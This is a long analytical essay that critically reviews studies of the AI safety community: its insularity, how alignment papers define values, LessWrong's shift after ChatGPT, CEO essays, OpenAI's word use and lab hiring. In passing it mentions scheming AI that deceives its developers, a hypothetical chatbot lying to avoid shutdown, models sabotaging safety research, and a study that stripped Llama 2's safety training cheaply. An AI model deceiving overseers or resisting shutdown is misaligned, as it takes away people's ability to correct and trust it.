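The most common criticism of this community is that its members mostly listen to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, by the journalist Celia Ford, reports that almost any safety researcher in the Bay Area has several close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a frontier lab. Even people who work on alignment professionally must earn the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent published methods. Ford also cites researchers who compare work on "scheming" AI, which deceives its developers to pursue its own goals, with research on ape language 50 years ago. In both cases, they say, a close-knit group risks seeing what it expects to see. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient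 Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the field.

The field's defenders can reply that universities shut them out first. Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. People who couldn't get grants, supervisors or a fair reading had good reason to set up their own institutes and forums.

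This explains the 2010s better than the present. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. Researchers still have practical reasons to stay outside universities, which can't afford to train frontier models. But when Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, he reported in 2023, one answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, a reason that can't be blamed on hostile professors.

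It also seems hard to enter the field from elsewhere. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and technology. They described moving into AI safety as their most complicated career change. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed and interviewed experts in AI safety and ethics. Those with technical backgrounds rated research on people as less useful than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Overall, the experts agreed that such research was valuable and underused in the field.

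*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* seems to offer harder evidence, though from only ten alignment papers. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked them for several signs of rigour. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (an organised attempt to make a system fail) of its central claim. Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common in the field, but the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from 0 to about 28%. Navaie also did all the coding alone. A larger study with two coders is under way.

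The test is also rather unfair to new research. Other teams usually try to replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper can't cite those attempts. A better test would take alignment papers that are two or three years old, search for later attempts to replicate them, and do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers. Without that comparison, the pilot can't show that safety researchers check each other's work less than other researchers do. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously.

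A community that suffered badly from groupthink would also argue less. McLean's interviewees disagreed about most of the questions in *Big Picture AI Safety*, including whether interpretability was worth the effort. On LessWrong, a commenter on the post *PSA: almost nobody is working on alignment* accepted that the incremental methods most researchers use might fail during an intelligence explosion, but called it a huge mistake to conclude that they don't help. Such arguments show that members think for themselves about solutions. They are weaker evidence of independent thinking about the premise that advanced AI could be catastrophic, since people who reject it are unlikely to take part.

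The critics have also struggled to get published. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that this was true of many of its papers. Earlier reviewers had said things like "too negative about the community" or "too general", so the editors arranged a more supportive process in which the contributors reviewed one another's work. Ahmed's paper on an inward-looking research community was therefore reviewed by people who largely shared the paper's outlook. Its claims may still be correct, but the same is true of claims in an Alignment Forum post.

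### What the origin of a belief can show

Suppose a researcher began to worry about AI because a friend lent her *Superintelligence*, and would be worrying about asteroids if he had lent her a different book. The loan explains why she holds the belief, but whether a highly capable AI would resist being switched off depends on how such systems work, not on what she read. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from.

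Émile Torres, another contributor to the special issue, told Hendrix that people almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now without effective altruism, transhumanism and related ideologies. This is debatable. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people, four decades before the community that Ahmed studied existed. Even if Torres is right, that would only explain why people are talking about AGI, and wouldn't show that they are wrong about AI.

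How researchers reached their views matters when people treat their agreement as evidence. If 100 researchers think AI could cause human extinction, and each reached that view by a different route, their agreement should carry some weight. It should carry much less if all 100 read the same three books as students, were trained on the same programmes and heard the same arguments from their friends, because they would be repeating a few judgements many times. Ahmed and colleagues can't say how many independent judgements there are, but they give good reasons to think there are far fewer than there are researchers who agree.

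Academics who avoided talking about AGI because colleagues might laugh at them weren't providing independent evidence against it either.

A study like this can also show how an idea gained influence and which alternatives lost out. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field, and that philanthropists pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms. A reader might mistake the safety field's views for a consensus among AI researchers, and knowing how the field became so prominent helps to correct this. Ahmed also calls the result a distortion, but to establish that she would need to know how prominent safety researchers should be, which depends partly on how dangerous AI is.

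Settling whether the beliefs are true requires other evidence. *The AI people have been right a lot*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the community's record. A sceptical reader replied that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines familiar decades earlier, and saw no clear evidence that the movement had changed the course of AI for the better. The warnings could still have been accurate even if safety work has not helped. Ahmed suggested a more direct test when she told Overthink she was curious what people who expect utopia or disaster within three to five years will say when the time is up.

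### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Safety researchers often describe alignment as making AI follow human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked what researchers mean by this. They started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 later papers that cited them, and kept the 94 that discussed value alignment more than in passing. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as fixed.

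They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. In a typical experiment, a model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. The researchers then train the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. Smart and colleagues object that this reduces values, which are complicated, vary between cultures and change over time, to a series of choices between two answers.

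The sample makes the last finding less surprising. All four starting papers come from research on training AI with human feedback, and one has "human preferences" in its title, so papers that cite them will naturally use preferences a lot. A sample that started from work on interpretability or the mathematics of rational agents would have looked different.

The coding is also less reliable than the paper suggests. The paper reports average agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the figures it lists for individual questions average about 70%. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but Cohen's kappa was 0.22, which is not much better than chance. They agreed much more reliably on whether papers treat values as measurable or as preferences, and hardly at all on whether papers treat values as fixed.

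Two of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 29 of the 94 papers in its sample gave the number of people who rated the model's answers, but also that 77% of the papers that used human raters did not. If those 29 papers are the remaining 23%, about 126 papers must have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. One of the figures may count annotators' answers rather than papers.

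The main finding is probably still right. A separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that some papers did not define value alignment and that the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow.

Whether it is a fault to postpone questions about human values depends partly on what a researcher expects from AI. Smart and colleagues quote an OpenAI paper on supervising superhuman models that explicitly assumes researchers can prevent the worst catastrophes without first settling hard questions about values. That order makes sense to someone who expects such models soon, since nearly everybody's values rule out extinction. For someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary product used by billions of people, the main question is whose values it follows, and postponing that question lets a few companies answer it.

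Published papers can't show whether their authors ever thought about this choice, but a study that Ahmed's original team began might. Princeton CITP announced a talk about two projects in progress, one on the community's epistemic culture and the other on the working practices of people in alignment. Ahmed told Overthink that, for the second, the team asked people what they do every day and how they know they are getting closer to their goal. In May 2025 she was still presenting "preliminary findings" from interviews with alignment researchers, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). No published version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

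## What forum posts and company statements reveal

Ahmed and colleagues treated online forums as one of the places where the safety community produces its knowledge. Forums also keep a dated record, so a researcher who starts work in 2024 can read what people posted in 2022, whereas interviews would rely on their memory of what they thought then.

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, which David Harket posted on LessWrong, examines how that forum's discussion of AI risk changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The research team collected 901 posts by 454 people, tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment", from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it, and classified 884 of the posts. Anyone can post on LessWrong once a moderator approves their first contribution, so the contributors include enthusiasts as well as researchers. The 558 people who answered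 the forum's 2023 survey had a median age of 29, and just over half worked in computing.

### From reading posts to counting them

The team first read widely in the forum and kept a journal about its jargon and habits. They then ran a topic model, a program that sorts texts into groups with similar vocabulary. It produced 108 groups, and they chose two whose activity seemed to change around the releases. Typical words in one were "agi", "think", "like" and "don't", which suggested a discussion of machines that can think. Typical words in the other were "language", "llm" (large language model) and "actor", which suggested a discussion of models acting on their own.

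The team read 20 of the most upvoted posts and comments from the two groups and found that both guesses were wrong. "Think" mostly came from people writing "I think", and "actor" was usually part of "bad actor", meaning a person who might use a language model to do harm.

The team drew two categories from this reading and from coding six more posts in detail. Abstract risk is danger from a future AI that pursues goals of its own, and people usually argue for it philosophically. The team's example is a post whose author argued that if someone randomly chose a plan that would succeed at a superhumanly ambitious project, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Tangible risk is mainly danger from people misusing systems that already exist, and people usually argue for it from evidence. The team's example is a report by researchers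 who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single graphics processor and less than $200.

Each definition combines the timing of the danger, its cause and the writer's way of arguing. These often go together, but not always. Suppose a researcher posts an experiment in which a current chatbot lies to stop people from shutting it down. The danger comes from the AI itself, as in abstract risk, but the system already exists and the argument is based on evidence, as in tangible risk. A lot of experimental alignment research is like this and doesn't clearly fit either category.

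To sort all 884 posts, the team wrote 32 example sentences for each category and had a program compare every post with them. One abstract example was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips", while a tangible one was about users tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measures how close two lists are. A post's score for a category is weighted 70% on its best-matching example and 30% on its average match across all 32.

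Suppose a post's best tangible match is 0.60 and its average is 0.20. Its tangible score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48. If its best abstract match is 0.50 and its average is 0.30, its abstract score is 0.44. The program would label this post tangible, with a "tangible lean" (the difference between the two scores) of +0.04.

To check the program, three people independently sorted 40 of the posts and then agreed on an answer for each. The program matched their agreed answer on 34 of the 40 (85%). The three coders had agreed with each other about 80% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two coders) of 0.615. The program's result is respectable, but with only 40 posts, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

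Mistakes that depend on a post's date are more worrying than random ones, which would make a real change harder to detect but wouldn't create one. At least one tangible example names ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before OpenAI announced it. A philosophical post from 2023 that mentions ChatGPT in passing would probably match that example better than an otherwise identical post from 2022, and the best match makes up most of the score. The team could test this by deleting product names from the posts and examples and rerunning the program.

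### What changed after ChatGPT

When the program sorted every post into one category or the other, tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. Among the roughly 55% of posts that matched one category fairly closely, the average tangible lean rose by 0.044 between the two years (effect size *d* = 0.41).

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual cases spread around their average. A *d* of 0.41 means the average post moved towards tangible risk by about two-fifths of a standard deviation. If you drew one post at random from each year, the later one would lean more towards tangible risk about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if nothing had changed. The study calls this effect medium to large, but under the convention it cites, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and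 0.8 is large, so 0.41 is between small and medium.

The team also describes 0.41 as their most conservative estimate, which is doubtful. Cohen's *h* is a similar measure for percentages, with the same conventional thresholds, and the rise from 28.5% to 39.5% gives an *h* of only about 0.23. Excluding posts that match neither category well favours posts that stick to one subject, and these may have changed more than the rest. The team based their cut-off partly on the 40-post check, where the program made only six mistakes, three of which had very low matching scores.

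After GPT-4, the discussion moved in the same direction, but less (*d* = 0.29), and the change was no longer statistically significant under a stricter cut-off. This doesn't show that ChatGPT had the bigger influence, because OpenAI released the two only three and a half months apart, and about 70% of the year after ChatGPT was also after GPT-4. Comparing posts from before and after GPT-4 has a similar problem, because some of the earlier posts were written after ChatGPT came out.

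The number of abstract posts almost certainly rose even though their share fell. The study's test statistic implies that one of the two years had more than twice as many posts as the other, and the forum was growing quickly, so the busier year was almost certainly the second. In that case, tangible posts roughly tripled, from about 80 to about 240, while abstract posts rose from around 200 to well over 300. The team similarly concludes that forum users remained concerned with existential risk and gave more of their attention to current systems.

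### Two camps or one debate

The study gives three figures for the share of authors who wrote about both kinds of risk. Only 3.8% of authors appeared in both of the topic model's groups, which made the team suspect that LessWrong contained two separate communities. Once the program had sorted all the posts, the overlap was 94%, and the team concluded that nearly everyone was taking part in one debate. When the team counted only the posts that most clearly belonged to a category, the overlap fell to 2.3%.

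The 3.8% comes from only two of 108 groups, and most authors will never post in both groups of any given pair. The 2.3% is low partly because few posts pass the strictest test. Someone who wrote five abstract posts and five tangible ones would count as interested in only one subject if only one of the ten passed.

A more basic problem is that the 94% can't be a share of all 454 authors. At most 39.5% of the 884 posts, or about 350, were tangible, so at most about 77% of the authors can have written one. The 94% may leave out people who posted only once, since they can't have written in both categories. A fairer test would take authors with at least, say, five posts and compare each person's mix of subjects with what chance would produce.

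The hand coding is better evidence of a shared debate. The three coders struggled to sort the posts because many posts discussed both kinds of risk.

### Other explanations for the shift

Harket's team thinks the community responded pragmatically to real technology. But an influx of new members could have changed the percentages in the same way, even if every existing member had kept to the same subjects. In spring 2023, the forum's moderators announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. They wrote that many new users seemed to have come to discuss AI rather than because they shared the forum's standards of argument, and that this had become much more extreme in the previous few months. In the comments, a member of the forum's team reported that traffic had doubled in a year. Harket's team could check this explanation by following authors who posted in both years.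 If their posts also became more tangible, newcomers can't be the whole cause.

The stricter rules may have changed the figures too. A moderator wrote that first posts about AI would face much higher scrutiny than most others because there were so many of them. The moderator's draft list of common failings included a number of recent, badly argued posts claiming that alignment is doomed. If moderators rejected posts like these, the share of posts about abstract risk would fall even if nobody had lost interest in it.

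The year before ChatGPT was also unusual. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a member of the LessWrong team reported that posts about AI had surged since April 2022, well before ChatGPT. The suggested causes included two very pessimistic posts by Yudkowsky, new models such as Google's PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and programmes bringing people into alignment research. Replies to Yudkowsky were likely to be abstract, so the share of abstract posts may have been unusually high in 2022 and might have fallen back even without ChatGPT.

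Harket's monthly chart appears to show tangible risk gaining ground before ChatGPT came out, which the team attributes to monthly averaging. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November, so this explanation makes sense if the chart simply joins a low November to a high December, but not if November's own average was high.

Still, ChatGPT probably made some difference, since it gave everyone on the forum something to test and write about. It is less clear whether their beliefs changed. Someone who posted about tricking chatbots in 2023 may still have thought that a future AI was the main danger. The study also didn't record when posters expected AGI or what they worked on.

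### Two chief executives describe the future

Leaders of AI companies write for a much wider audience, which includes investors, regulators and possible recruits. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares only two essays, both well known, through close reading. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* a few weeks later, at about ten times the length. Barkett examines what each essay includes, what it leaves out and how its author claims authority over the future.

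Barkett finds four rhetorical strategies in both.

| Strategy | Altman's essay | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the role of prophet while playing it | Admits to "high-stakes challenges", then returns at once to the benefits | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that human lifespans will double |
| Making AGI look like the next step in history | Goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age | Presents AI as a faster route to democratic values that people were already approaching |
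| Admitting problems without changing the conclusion | Accepts that jobs will change, but points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter | Discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then forecasts 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 |
| Making the company seem essential without presenting it as a business | Uses "we" for humanity and for the people building AI | Mentions Anthropic only twice, and no competitors or investors |

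The evidence for the first strategy is stronger for Amodei than for Altman. Amodei spends much of his opening explaining why he dislikes grandiose talk about AI. Barkett treats a passage from Altman as a shorter version of this, but the passage only concedes that AI brings risks, which is the third strategy. Barkett considers the objection that Amodei's opening is ordinary hedging and answers that real hedging would narrow the predictions that follow. But Amodei's five limits, which include the speed of the physical world and the need for data, arguably do narrow them, and Barkett calls the limits a real analytical effort.

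The fourth strategy is hard to disprove. Barkett counts Amodei's near silence about Anthropic as a strategy, but if Amodei had praised the company on every page, a critic could have called the essay an advertisement.

Barkett's main conclusion is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements share a structure partly because the companies share a position. Both are building a technology with enormous stakes under little regulation, and they need to explain why they should be the ones to do it. Barkett argues this because the companies compete, their leaders have very different public images, and each has reasons to sound unlike the other. Barkett accepts that imitation, coordination and market pressure may also have contributed.

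The similarity may have other causes. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two companies aren't independent cases. Many hopeful essays about technology may also have the same structure. The choice of texts makes agreement more likely too. Amodei begins by saying that he and Anthropic have mostly talked about risks, so this essay is unusual for them. A comparison of what the two leaders say about danger might have found less in common. Barkett recommends studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Looking for the four strategies in essays by people who don't run an AI company would be just as useful.

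### Counting words in company documents

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025, 424 of them articles on its website. They counted certain words in the articles, then read many of the relevant ones. In 2024 the articles contained 687 uses of "safe" and related words, 386 of "risk" and seven of "ethics". Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of "ethics". The word appeared most often in the announcement of a new compliance officer, because it was part of his old job title at Uber.

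The counts also suggest a change more relevant to AGI. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe", 57 times against 64. In 2024 it used "alignment" 40 times and "safe" about 17 times as often. One explanation is that the company moved from discussing the goals of future systems to discussing the safety of its products. But "safe" can refer to child protection as easily as to superintelligence.

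Word counts can mislead here, as they did with "actor" on LessWrong. "Policy" appears 143 times in OpenAI's articles from 2017, more than in any other year. This probably reflects the company's heavy work on reinforcement learning at the time, rather than a preoccupation with government. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an AI uses to choose its next action.

Companies can also edit their archives. Wilfley and colleagues used saved copies of OpenAI's website to show that the company first filed *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone. A researcher who relied on the current site might conclude that OpenAI had never presented the article as being about alignment.

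### Three manifestos

The three texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared differ from one another much more than Altman's and Amodei's do. MIRI calls for a global "off switch" that would let governments halt AI development. Andreessen argues that free markets and more technology can solve every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants research to start from what communities need, and considers deciding not to build something a legitimate result.

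Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. Without that remedy, MIRI predicts extinction, Andreessen predicts stagnation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute predicts deeper inequality.

The word "unless" weakens this finding considerably. A doctor who says you will die unless you have an operation isn't a fatalist, because she is telling you what you can do about it. The Distributed AI Research Institute explicitly rejects the idea that AI must develop in one particular way. If its text counts as deterministic, almost any warning about AI would too.

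The findings are also hard to generalise because the study uses only one text for each group. The texts date from 2022, 2023 and 2025, so some of the differences between the groups may come from changes in AI over those years. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy, such as the 2023 American rule that used computing power as a sign of danger. But they say they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

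The study helps to fill a gap left by McLean, who couldn't interview anyone from MIRI. MIRI's manifesto sets out the organisation's position, though it can't show how far the staff agree with it. The study also allows a rough test of Barkett's argument, because it includes Andreessen's text. Like Altman and Amodei, Andreessen presents technology as the engine of human progress, but he makes none of their careful concessions and dismisses critics as Luddites. So hopeful essays about technology don't all follow the same pattern. An investor may be freer to insult regulators than a company that needs their trust, which would fit Barkett's view that position matters. But this is only one comparison, and the difference could simply reflect Andreessen's personality.

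### What the companies hire for

Hiring commits a company to paying a salary, while a chief executive can describe the end of disease in an essay at almost no cost. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were advertising in early March 2026.

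Sales and related work had become the largest category of open jobs at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the previous year, its share rose from 18% to 28% at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up only 7% of openings at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. OpenAI's 21 chip development jobs were 3% of its openings, so it had roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. It was also advertising 15 jobs on a consumer device that seems to be portable and have a camera.

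The two essays that Barkett studied hardly mention customers, but the companies were looking for many people to work with customers. The share of job openings for engineers and others who help clients use AI rose from 11% to 17% at OpenAI and from 5% to 11% at Anthropic. Denain and Hutcheson infer that many customers struggle to make full use of what they buy. Van Lente's idea that promises turn into requirements helps explain these openings, since a company that has promised investors fast-growing sales has to employ people to make those sales.

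None of this shows that the companies have stopped expecting AGI. A lab that expected AGI in 2028 would still need revenue in 2026. The small share of research jobs could mean that the companies see themselves as ordinary software businesses, or that they expect AI to do the research soon.

Some job postings suggest a particular kind of AI. Anthropic, for example, was hiring for a team that builds realistic simulations where AI agents can practise long tasks. This fits the steady progress that most of Field's frontier-lab interviewees expected.

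Denain and Hutcheson note several limits of this evidence. A posting describes a job that a company wants to fill, not the staff it already has, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Shares can also mislead, since research's share would fall if a company doubled its research openings but quadrupled its sales openings. Rivals read postings too, so a company can keep a sensitive project off its hiring page. xAI openly advertised 27 jobs for people who produce or label training data, while other labs tend to hire such people through contractors or less visibly.

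### Why leaders' statements say little about their staff

Altman and Amodei wrote their essays under their own names, for the public, about companies they run. If Barkett is right that anyone in their position would feel pressure to write this way, the essays are weak evidence of what Altman and Amodei privately expect, and weaker evidence of what the thousands of employees who had no part in writing them expect.

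Some of those employees have publicly taken a more cautious position. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports on a July 2026 open letter in which senior staff urged the US government to slow AI development until safety and security measures could catch up. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their own companies. Nobody could have predicted the letter from Altman's essay, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the essay was almost two years old by then and his views may also have changed.

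A petition doesn't show the average view among a company's employees. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Some who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, while others may have agreed but worried about their jobs.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. They wrote to its oversight bodies that the dismissals, and how people discussed them inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports their warning of a "chilling" effect on employees. All three dispute their own dismissals, and their account doesn't establish how common the fear is. If they are right, though, silence from OpenAI's staff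 after that autumn is even weaker evidence that the staff agree with their leaders.

Employees who don't want to sign a letter can still write freely on LessWrong, where most people use pseudonyms. Some of the 454 authors in Harket's study may well have worked at frontier labs, but researchers can't compare pseudonymous posts with what the writers' employers said.

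## Whether expectations decide which problems researchers choose

Safety researchers often explain their work by describing the AI they expect. Ajeya Cotra, for example, preferred black-box evaluations partly because of how soon she expected AGI. Her forecast may well have determined her preference, but people don't always know why they chose something, and citing a forecast is more flattering than saying they took the job they were offered.

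If expectations decide which problems researchers choose, then a researcher who had expected a different kind of AGI, or the same kind at a different date, would have worked on something else, even with the same job, tools and colleagues. Suppose she studies how language models store facts because she thinks a language model will become AGI by 2030. She then becomes convinced that AGI needs an entirely new design and won't arrive before 2050. If her next project is also about how language models store facts, her forecast had little effect on her choice. Her current project is a poor test because she may have to finish it to get her degree or keep her grant.

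The expectations that shape a researcher's work may also be someone else's. A junior researcher at a company may have no opinion about AGI and still spend three years on a problem that a director chose because of the director's own view of AGI. An interviewer who spoke only to the junior researcher would miss the director's reason.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Why a researcher picks a problem | What we should see if this is right |
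|---|---|---|
| Expectation | It matters most for the AGI she expects | She changes problems when her forecast changes, even if her job and tools don't |
| Testability | She can run experiments on it with today's models | People with very different forecasts take it up soon after a suitable model appears |
| Funding and jobs | Somebody will pay her to work on it | Topics follow grants and vacancies, and people drop them when the money stops |
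| Selection | People who already favoured it joined the field, while others left | The field's topics change although few individuals change theirs |

All four can operate at once. A donor who expects AGI soon might pay for a fellowship that teaches people to experiment on language models, and people who would rather do mathematics don't apply. The fellows' beliefs will closely match their work, but an interviewer can't tell from that match which of the four mattered most.

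Researchers may even form their expectations about AGI after they choose their problems. Jasmine Sun's friend at Berkeley described doctoral students who picked topics with lab jobs in mind. Five years later, some of them may sincerely tell an interviewer that they picked those topics because of what they expected from AGI.

### From hypothetical agents to language models

In the early 2010s, researchers at MIRI worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. A decade later, technical safety research consisted largely of experiments on language models. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a critical history of this change in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). His account is a participant's testimony that relies heavily on his own memory and on what colleagues told him.

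The change began when Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. He called this prosaic AGI. In that case, safety researchers could look for ways to align the kind of system that machine learning already produced, instead of waiting for a theory of intelligence. Christiano was responding to people who thought nobody could do useful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and to others who thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible.

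This fits the view that expectations decide which problems researchers choose, since a new forecast led to a new research programme. But two people can agree about what AGI will be made of and still prefer very different research. Ngo, for example, thinks events have vindicated the forecast, yet he is enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to understand and align neural networks.

By about 2018 there were three proposals for scalable oversight. In Christiano's, many AI systems that imitate people would work together on tasks too hard for any one of them. In Geoffrey Irving's, AI systems would debate each other in front of a human judge. In Jan Leike's, AI assistants would help people evaluate the next, more capable AI. According to Ngo, the engineering these researchers did soon had little to do with the theory behind their proposals. They mostly developed reinforcement learning from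 human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's choices between its outputs, starting with simple behaviours in toy environments and moving on to language models.

Safety researchers also helped create the models they wanted to study. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that the company wanted a language model people could talk to seriously about human values. Ngo says the needs of alignment research were a significant part of Amodei's case for scaling up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. This complicates the testability explanation, because the people who built GPT-3 were acting on what they expected to need, while a university researcher who starts experimenting on it is responding to what is available.

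The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a real or simulated body. One team trained AI characters in virtual worlds. For a while it was building a huge one called Gaia, in which the characters were supposed to hunt and eat each other, as animals did during evolution. As Ngo remembers it, even DeepMind's work on language in 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like environments. OpenAI was training GPT-2 at the time. Both companies wanted to build AGI, so their leaders' different beliefs about how to get there are a natural explanation for their different projects.

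Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. He argued that text contains the knowledge of people who have bodies, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. DeepMind's leaders may have changed their research because their expectations had changed. But Irving also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he urged his new colleagues to do better. Fear of losing to a rival would have been enough reason to train a language model, whether or not anyone at DeepMind thought intelligence needs a body.

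Leike's time at DeepMind shows that a researcher's own forecast may have little effect on what they work on inside an organisation. In a 2019 talk to the safety team, he argued that AGI could arrive in about six years by scaling up existing methods. According to Ngo, almost nobody there agreed. That same year, Leike worked with Ngo and another colleague on teaching characters in virtual environments to follow written instructions. He was working in the kind of environment DeepMind believed in, even though his own forecast was based on scaling. He moved to OpenAI in 2021.

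Anthropic's first paper, which Ngo quotes, gives testability as the reason for the change. According to the paper, alignment researchers once had an excuse for working on theory or narrow sub-problems, because there were no capable general-purpose AI systems to investigate, but language models had removed that excuse. Hubinger gave McLean much the same reason for MIRI's earlier choice of theory.

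### Ngo's criticism and a defence

Ngo thinks people used forecasts to justify what they already wanted to do, and that forecasts didn't guide this work very much. His main example is the argument about "overhangs". Suppose a simple trick would make language models much more capable. If companies discover it in 2022, progress speeds up a little. If they discover it in 2030, when they have far more computing power, AI might improve so abruptly that nobody has time to react. By this reasoning, a safety researcher should help find the trick early.

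Ngo objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would still slow progress. That assumption fails if safety researchers speed up everything. He suspects that many of them wanted to do something that felt important, and that important-looking work tends to come with money, prestige and access to powerful people. He says this was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

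Ngo also points out that some researchers defended language models as a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, yet people described as alignment researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning. He regards this inconsistency as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because someone could reasonably fear an AI that learned everything by trial and error in a virtual world and be much less afraid of a language model with some reinforcement learning at the end of its training.

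Ngo also makes an observation about OpenAI's early RLHF papers that is harder to answer. He thinks a far-sighted person interested only in more capable AI would have done very little differently in them. If he is right, we can't tell from the papers whether the researchers who wrote them were worried about AGI, and a historian who used them as evidence of worry would be assuming the conclusion.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended this kind of work in the comments under Ngo's essay, saying he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place. A researcher who wants to know whether debate helps people supervise AI has to try ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first. Otherwise debate might seem to work when the people labelling the answers were responsible for all the improvement. This makes RLHF a sensible first experiment for anyone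 interested in supervising advanced AI, regardless of when they expect it to arrive.

Marks thinks researchers may be able to develop AI in successive generations, each safe and useful enough to help make the next one safe. Given that expectation, making the next model slightly less likely to sabotage safety research seems very valuable. Ngo replied that the plan is fragile because people have no reliable signal of how close an AI is to taking over, so they could keep believing the plan was working until it failed.

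Marks and Ngo each conceded some points. Marks agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect, and that he should change course if research like Christiano's turned out to have made things worse. He doubted that it had, since today's models mostly don't cause havoc and reason largely in text that people can read. Ngo learned from a reader that Yudkowsky had praised an early OpenAI paper on using human feedback to train a model to summarise text. He wrote that this moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Another reader added that Yudkowsky had mainly liked that the researchers measured how their method broke down when they pushed it too far.

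Neither man disputes that AGI may well come from neural networks, but they disagree about how science makes progress. Marks trusts research that has to prove itself in practical use, and thinks people who rely on argument alone easily fall for intellectual fads. Ngo wants researchers to be curious the way Darwin was about birds and beetles, and thinks they learn very little by asking only whether a method works. None of the four explanations accounts for this difference well. Among researchers with similar forecasts, the kind of science they prefer may affect which problems they choose more than the forecasts do.

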